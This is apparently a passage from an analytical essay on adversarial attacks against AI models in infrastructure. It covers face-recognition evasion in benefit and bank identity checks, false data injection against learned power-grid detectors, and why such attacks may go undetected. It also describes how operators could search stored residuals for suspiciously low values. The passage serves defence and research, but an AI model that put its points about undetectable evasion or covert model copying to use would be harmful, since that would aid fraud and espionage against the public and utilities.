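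The recorded attacks on AI come from other fields. Besides the phishing pages, the NIST taxonomy's second example of evasion outside the laboratory involves the face recognition used to verify people claiming government benefits. Banks and public agencies use similar checks to verify customers online. Generated attacks could probably resemble recorded ones most closely in these checks, because the model accepts pictures from the public, a fraudster gains money by fooling it, and a generated face can be used in an attack without further work. An attacker with false grid readings would still need access to the meters to use them.

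A bank that keeps rejected attempts to fool its face checks could also test directly whether a generator's attacks are realistic, by comparing the two using the measures that researchers now apply to staged attacks. Rejected attempts leave out the frauds that succeeded, so the bank would have to add cases that customers reported later. Nobody could run the same test for false data injection on a power grid, because there is no collection of recorded attacks.

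### Attacks that nobody noticed

The lack of recorded attacks on AI models in infrastructure may mean only that nobody has noticed or reported them. Successful evasion raises no alarm, and many plants keep too few logs to investigate afterwards. According to the Siemens warning, some owners may not realise that their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the connection. Much of what is public about the Monterrey case comes from the attacker's own files, which investigators rarely obtain.

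Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested people were guessing, and the researchers did not use them.

The absence of public reports is good evidence against frequent attacks that are fairly easy to spot, but not against rare or well-hidden ones. Suppose that 100 attacks on AI models in infrastructure took place in a year, and that each had a 2% chance of being recognised and made public. There would be a 13% chance of hearing about none of them. If that chance were 10% for each attack, a year without any reports would be almost impossible.

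There are also reasons to think such attacks really are rare. Most attackers want an effect, such as a blackout, a flooded street or a payment, and an unexplained blackout leads to an investigation even if the detector raised no alarm. Attackers also have easier options, such as controllers with default passwords, and few learned false-data detectors are in service for them to attack. None of these reasons applies to spying. An intruder who copies a model to extract household data or a plant's operating patterns causes no visible disruption and may leave nothing for an investigator to find.

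Operators could check some of this with data they already have. A control centre that stores its residuals could search them for periods when $J$ was suspiciously low, as Liu, Wu and Liu found it was for generated readings. A faulty meter or software that fills gaps in the data might also produce a low value, so each case would need a closer look. The search would miss the same attacks as the two-sided test, but it would require few resources, and a confirmed case would be the first recorded attack on a grid that researchers could compare with their generated ones.
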